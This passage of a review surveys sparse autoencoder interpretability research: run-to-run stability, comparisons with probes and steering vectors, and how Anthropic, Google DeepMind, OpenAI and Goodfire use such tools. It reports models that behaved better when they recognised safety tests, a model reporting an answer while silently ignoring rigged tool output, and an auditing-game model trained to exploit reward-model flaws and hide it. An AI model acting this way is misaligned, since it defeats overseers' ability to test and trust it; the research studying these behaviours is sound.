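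In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between runs is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionaries were narrower and the matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and let several features share a match. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none.

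The features that almost never reappeared fired less often and had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable features and four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both reconstruction and the model's predictions. Stable features fired only about 2.4 times as often, so their higher frequency can't explain the greater damage. The unstable features also tended to represent more superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

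Individual unstable features didn't recur across runs, but unstable features occupied the same region each time. A simple classifier trained to recognise them from their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7. The researchers also created artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional space. Autoencoders recovered that space but divided it into different features in each run. Sun and colleagues had found the same pattern among dense features.

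However, the unstable features effectively use about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones use about 80%. Two unrelated regions that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier is better evidence than the overlap alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had competitive SAEBench scores. But training made some of its features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable features help with reconstruction.

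### Does more data help?

Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For Gemma 2 2B, the percentages of features shared with the reference were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
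| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Good reconstruction needed much less data than feature matching did. Even with 5 million tokens, the loss recovered was only slightly below the reference, although hardly any BatchTopK features matched. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well before its features have stabilized.

These figures don't show how well two full-length runs would agree, and they may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the paper's three example matched pairs, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. The upward trend is still consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases overlap.

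### Is there one true dictionary?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge as both amounts grow, provided that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and that training can find it. These are strong assumptions, and repeated runs suggest that at least one fails in practice. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

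Although training runs disagree on some features, the features that reappeared in nearly every run on GPT-2 carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The language model may still represent a concept that is missing from one dictionary, and another run may find it. Where runs agree only on the subspace that a group of features spans, it makes more sense to study the group together than to interpret each feature separately.

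Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that a dictionary is correct. When L0 is too low, training can favour mixed features over the true ones, so independent runs could all converge on the same incorrect dictionary.

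## Do improved sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Researchers often want to detect or control a concept they can already name, such as harmful intent. They may not need a dictionary of thousands of features for this, because simpler methods can work from a small set of labelled examples. In 2025, several teams compared these methods with sparse autoencoders, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

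### Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To train one, a researcher runs the language model on some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, and saves the activations. Training then finds weights $w$ and a bias $b$ such that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for activations from texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The usual score is the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher reading to a random example with the concept than to a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

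A steering vector is a direction that one adds to the model's activations to make its output express a concept. The simplest way to get one is to subtract the mean activation without the concept from the mean activation with it:

$$v = \bar{x}_{with} - \bar{x}_{without}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same vector can also detect the concept, using $v \cdot x$ as the reading.

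The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation is $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $n$ is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and returns $c$. But the concept changes only the first number, so the right vector for adding it is (1, 0). The difference of means gives this vector if the noise has the same average in activations with and without the concept. A sparse autoencoder feature also has two separate directions, an encoder row that detects the concept and a decoder direction that can add it.

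### Detecting harmful requests

In the March 2025 post that also introduced the penalty on frequent features, Smith and colleagues tested whether Google DeepMind's autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. The team thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would avoid this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

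The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team added jailbreaks (instructions meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words they contained. A test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions.

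The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also considered the possibility that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would do badly even with a perfect dictionary.

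In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the sparse probes were not a good test of autoencoders. In his view, they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if the dictionary were perfect. He would consider it fairer to have a person choose the probe's features based on their meanings. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the information missing from the reconstructions.

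### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Any single task could be a bad fit for autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on them. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

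They tested how much a practitioner would gain from having autoencoder probes as an option. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with autoencoder probes included. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

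With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. The team then tried harder conditions, where it expected meaningful features to be more useful:

| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
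| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over a linear probe |
| Changed test data | 8 tasks, with translated or altered text | Linear probe better |

The experiment with wrong labels compared one autoencoder probe with one linear probe, because incorrect validation labels would have made the choice of method unreliable.

In one of the tasks with changed data, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. Its automatic explanation, "mentions of living rooms", leaves out that the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. The researchers also had a language model rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones, which is close to the test Marks prefers. Removing them raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the changed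 data had lowered it.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. That study took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily to the ordinary methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a recurring pattern in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

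Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs, from the original ReLU autoencoder to Matryoshka, on Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs had better sparsity-fidelity curves, but they did only slightly better at probing, and the trend was not statistically significant.

### AxBench

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from automatic explanations of Gemma Scope features, so each should already have a feature in the dictionary. GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 training examples per concept for the supervised methods.

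For steering, a language model judges whether each response expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. Each of the three scores is 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method therefore gets no credit for filling a response with the concept if the response ignores the question. The table shows averages over the four layers:

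| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, original feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering.

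Much of the autoencoder's failure at detection came from inaccurate explanations of its features. Using the labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a classifier that only counts words did about as well, so the task may not require a deep representation of the concept. Choosing features this way didn't help steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the autoencoder at steering, which would make sense if its direction cancels noise instead of representing the concept.

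### Choosing better features for steering

Researchers usually explain a feature by the text that activates it, but this may not reveal how the feature affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that fires on the word "primary". Turning it up strongly made Gemma repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature promoted the word "hair", although its activations didn't match that word. At the right strength, it produced coherent text about hair.

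To find features of the second kind, they increase a feature's activation while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". The output score measures how much this raises the probability of the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes. If the token it promotes most rises from a negligible probability to 0.8 and becomes the model's top prediction, the score is about 0.8. High output scores occur mostly in later layers, and few features promote the same tokens they respond to.

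The table shows steering scores for Gemma 2 9B. The filtered results include only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

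Arad and colleagues attribute a two- to threefold improvement to feature selection, but they are comparing their filtered results with AxBench's figures. At layer 31, about three quarters of the increase was present before filtering, so it must come from other differences between the experiments. The filter also removes concepts with weak features, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The experiment shows that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder will have a feature that steers well for any given concept.

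*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has the same limitation. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic explanations with labels from people, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they tested how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, then kept the 50 best matches that also had a sufficient output score. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

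On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. But the tags were simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that simpler tags can't fully explain this result, because their features nearly matched prompting on the score for expressing the concept. Very sparse autoencoders did no better than denser ones, so a low L0 may not matter much for steering.

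Other selection methods also help. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering on all three models tested, though the relative gain was smallest on the largest model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. Features that point in a similar direction to a linear probe can work about as well, so when a concept has split into several features, it may help to include several of them. But using a probe this way requires labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

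Autoencoders also beat good baselines in some cases. Karvonen and others found that, when labelled data was scarce, switching off autoencoder features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider this a niche success, since a regular expression is a simple concept that probably has its own feature.

### Random models and random dictionaries

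A more serious concern is that autoencoders might get good scores even when there is nothing meaningful to find. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and others reported that autoencoders can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which have not learned anything. Anthropic's 2023 test with shuffled weights suggests this happens because even a random transformer gives each token its own activation, so many features can fire on a single token.

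A random model is a useful control for automatic explanations, but results from it don't show that features from trained models are meaningless. On tests that require learned concepts, such as recovering the board state in chess and Othello, autoencoders do far better when trained on activations from a trained model than from a random one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. They tried three versions:

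- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 features and 500 million tokens. These are their headline results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

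| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a partly random dictionary can get these scores, the scores alone can't prove that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts. This is a strong reason to include partly random dictionaries as controls when proposing a new design.

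But similar scores don't show that training achieves nothing. The partly random version leaves 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the fully trained one, which is 40% more error. None of the three versions is completely random, either. With the decoder frozen, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire. With the encoder frozen, each random row is still applied to the activations of a trained language model, so the texts that score highest may well have something in common.

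The soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any concept's direction, so training can raise the similarity between them substantially, from about 0 to about 0.6.

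Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%. The directions they found belonged mostly to the most common concepts. These results suggest that TopK's fixed budget can have advantages that reconstruction scores don't measure, at least on data like this.

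### Finding concepts nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results come from testing autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Building a probe or steering vector requires a known concept, because someone has to label the examples. An autoencoder produces candidate concepts, so it may help when nobody knows what to look for. For instance, a researcher might use it to find an unexpected trait that biases a model's decisions. This defence is plausible, but other methods can generate ideas too, so autoencoders need to be compared with them on this kind of task.

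Generating hypotheses about text is the best-tested case. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder feature for full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. When they ran an ordinary linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the simpler method gave the same clue.

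They found something similar in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of these labels turned out to be wrong. A linear probe also revealed such errors, but on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the probe did, possibly because the autoencoder had learned the feature without using the faulty labels.

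Smith and colleagues also noticed, because of an autoencoder feature for question marks, that only the harmless prompts in their harmful-request data contained questions. They didn't try to find this flaw with a simpler method, but thought one would plausibly have worked, given more time. They removed the flaw before comparing the detectors, so the linear probe beat the autoencoder on data that the autoencoder had helped to clean.

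The evidence is less clear for comparing models. OpenAI has compared feature activations before and after fine-tuning to study misaligned behaviour, but the model-specific features in Anthropic's crosscoders were often hard to interpret. Interpretable differences alone don't show that an autoencoder was necessary. An obvious baseline is to have a language model read both models' answers to the same prompts and list the differences. We can't tell from Anthropic's crosscoder result which approach would find more.

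In a 2025 auditing game, teams looked for a hidden objective that the game's designers had trained into a language model. Autoencoders had seemed promising for this task, but a simpler baseline also worked well: semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning. Marks, who worked on the game, concluded that such tasks need interpretability less often than he had thought. However, semantic search requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

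Marks thinks interpretability is more useful when people know the concept but can't get data that isolates it than when they are looking for unknown problems. His example is removing gender bias from a classifier of professions, where a person can pick out the gender features by their meaning, without labelled data on gender. Here too, the simple method of deleting gendered words from the text did well, removing much of the bias. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but he thinks the argument still holds for concepts that no list of words can capture. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since anyone willing to put so much work into interpretability could collect better data instead.

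## What have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI concluded about the method?

All three laboratories published large sparse autoencoders in mid-2024. Each still uses them, but as one tool among several, and has put much of its newer effort elsewhere.

### Anthropic's use of features in audits

Anthropic first presented features as a possible route to safety checks. Its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained features for deception, racism and bioweapon production, and Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, thought they could lead to tools that detect or even prevent a model's misbehaviour. For a day, the company let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up on every word, and the model brought the bridge into every answer. This showed that a feature could control a large model, but it did not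 show that features could be used to build a reliable safety check.

Anthropic has since used features mainly to investigate models before release. One concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was that it behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. According to its system card, researchers looked for features that had become more active on such tests during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several of these features represented fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

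In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one case, it had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph, built from sparse autoencoder features, helped explain why. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem, and when it wrote its final answer, it attended more to this early result than to the tool's.

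In this case, however, the auditors got the explanation from a newer method and used the graph of features only to check it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. For an activation $x$ and a description $z$, training minimises

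$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(x)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. As in a sparse autoencoder, the aim is to reconstruct the activation through a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is now a short text instead of a small set of active features.

The team trains the reconstructor by ordinary regression. It trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, because word choices are discrete and so have no gradient. For example, if the verbaliser writes three descriptions of one activation and the reconstructions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

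This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the team encourages readable text by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the copies explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two copies don't seem to have developed a private code.

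The method can suggest explanations that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker before that word appeared, and long before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. Supporters of sparse autoencoders had hoped to use dictionaries for this kind of open-ended search.

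The descriptions are often wrong in their details, though. In one case, the verbaliser quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Broad themes and claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable. These findings come from claims about the text, which researchers can check more easily than claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to add information because its encoder is only a weighted sum and a threshold, which is a good reason to keep dictionaries as a check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between descriptions and features, although they had trouble measuring it because the descriptions are more specific.

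The other drawback is the amount of compute required. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. The team considers this infeasible for monitoring a model throughout its training, whereas sparse autoencoders and linear probes might need little enough compute to be practical.

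### Searching for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods on a version of the 2025 auditing game. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its designers had trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models.

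Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model flaws that connected those habits.

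In an earlier version of the experiment, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training text included the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. For the new comparison, the team trained both kinds of autoencoder only on generic text.

The comparison still favoured the natural language autoencoder in one respect. Its two halves started as copies of the target, so their weights already contained what the target had learned from the documents. The sparse autoencoder did not start from a copy. This setup is realistic, since a company auditing its own model could also start from copies of it. But some of what the auditor learned may have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than from the activation it was describing.

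The auditors also failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the target's habits than auditors without the natural language autoencoder. When auditors could search the pretraining text, which included the invented documents, simple searches worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

Anthropic also continues to work on dictionaries. In May 2026, it published an informal report on using features' connections to later parts of a model to predict which features will steer it. The following month, a report from its fellows programme on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders described sparse autoencoders in general as a valuable tool.

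### Google DeepMind's change of priority

Google DeepMind put much of its effort into building dictionaries for other researchers. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Many of the experiments on absorption, probing and steering relied on this collection, which few academic groups could have afforded to train.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The immediate reason was its finding that linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and with less compute. The team also cited similar results from other groups and persistent faults such as missing concepts and absorption. It still saw some use for the method, but it no longer expected sparse autoencoders to transform interpretability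 and suspected that the field had put too much effort into them.

Nine months later, the same team released the much larger Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on such tools is now a lower priority and offers the collection as a resource for the community. McDougall and colleagues are interested in analysing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

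The two decisions are compatible. By late 2025, the team had a recipe that combined learned thresholds, Matryoshka training and a penalty on dense features, and it doubted that more design changes would make much difference. But the existing design could still help people explore a model, and a public release saves each group from having to train its own dictionaries.

Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Four layers of each model have a wider selection of dictionaries, with up to a million features. The team made the chat dictionaries by fine-tuning the base ones on Gemma's responses to users' prompts, because its earlier work had found that most features carry over from a base model to its chat version.

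Google DeepMind recommends a width of 262,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people looking for features related to a behaviour. The highest of the three L0 ranges in its Gemma 3 release is 90 to 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be at least 200 for Gemma 2 2B. If they are right and the estimate also applies to Gemma 3, many of these features may be mixtures of concepts.

McDougall and colleagues also list problems for others to work on. Some are practical, such as explaining how jailbreaks succeed or checking whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Others involve testing the autoencoders themselves, for example by looking for tasks for comparing them with simple baselines.

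In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it now prefers to start with a specific safety problem instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The team prefers to try the simplest method first and use a more complicated one only if it does better on a measurable task. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder is worth using when it beats a probe or a well-chosen prompt.

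### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI had hoped that features from GPT-4 would help people monitor and steer language models. Its best-known use of sparse autoencoders since then has been to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

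In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They ran the model on the same prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the model with the highest-ranked features to see which affected its behaviour.

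The most influential feature, a "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the misaligned model behave better. This suggests that the bad examples had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned in earlier training. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

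This is one of the more convincing uses of a dictionary, because the researchers didn't know in advance which concept they were looking for. The dictionary divided the change in activations into parts, and the texts that activated one of those parts suggested what had happened. The researchers could have calculated the average change without a dictionary, and that direction might have steered the model just as well, but it wouldn't have explained the change.

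However, a feature can become more active without causing the behaviour, and the method requires two versions of a model. OpenAI addressed both problems in December 2025 in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Researchers took a good and a bad answer from the same model, used gradients to estimate how much each feature had contributed to each answer, and looked for the features whose contributions differed most. In one experiment the model gave broadly misaligned answers, and in another it endorsed users' unreasonable beliefs. A feature associated with provocative language ranked first in both.

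### Training models with sparse weights

OpenAI has also tried making the language model itself easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They hoped this would keep the connections from becoming tangled, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves a model's tangled connections as they are and looks for a simpler description of its activations.

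The team found the circuit for each task by removing every part of the model that the task didn't need. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The model did this with a handful of parts, including one neuron that detected a quotation mark and another that distinguished single marks from double ones. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss.

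These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The approach is therefore no substitute for methods that analyse the large models companies already use. The team also had early results with small "bridges" that translate between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one, which might eventually make the approach useful for existing models.

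### Are the neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the main reason for training dictionaries. Cammarata, who had helped popularise the superposition explanation, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks use one neuron to represent unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape shared by cats and cars. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. He calls the broader process recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern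 and adds related ones as training continues. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also blames the architecture of the early image model. When he retrained it with more modern components but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

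Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often along with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and how broadly a job is defined, and he warns against relying on a single score. Among strong activations that he examined more closely, about 97% of cases didn't look like arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

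In 2023, a project Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, have one main meaning. Since the model is the same, better tools and a different standard must account for the increase, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

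### Objections and follow-up work

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he didn't think the essay significantly changed the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, a newsroomamerica.com report (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said in the same report that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

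The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains Cammarata's view with an invented example that helps show why the definition matters. A neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin seems to have no common theme until one notices that Italy produces all of them. But a clever enough reader can find a connection between almost any set of examples, so the explanation is convincing only if it predicts what else will activate the neuron, as the V shape seems to do for the cat and car neuron.

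In November, Goodfire published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when a neuron will fire. To test sparsity, they kept only the strongest neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In one Qwen model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer increased the prediction loss by only 2.9%. That count excludes an additional block of neurons that runs on every token, which they left intact.

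A test on 23 open models makes this result look less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A larger model can therefore have cleaner neurons and still be harder to explain, because more of them matter at once. Nanda has a related concern that a neuron whose usual role is known could play a different one when it fires in combination with others.

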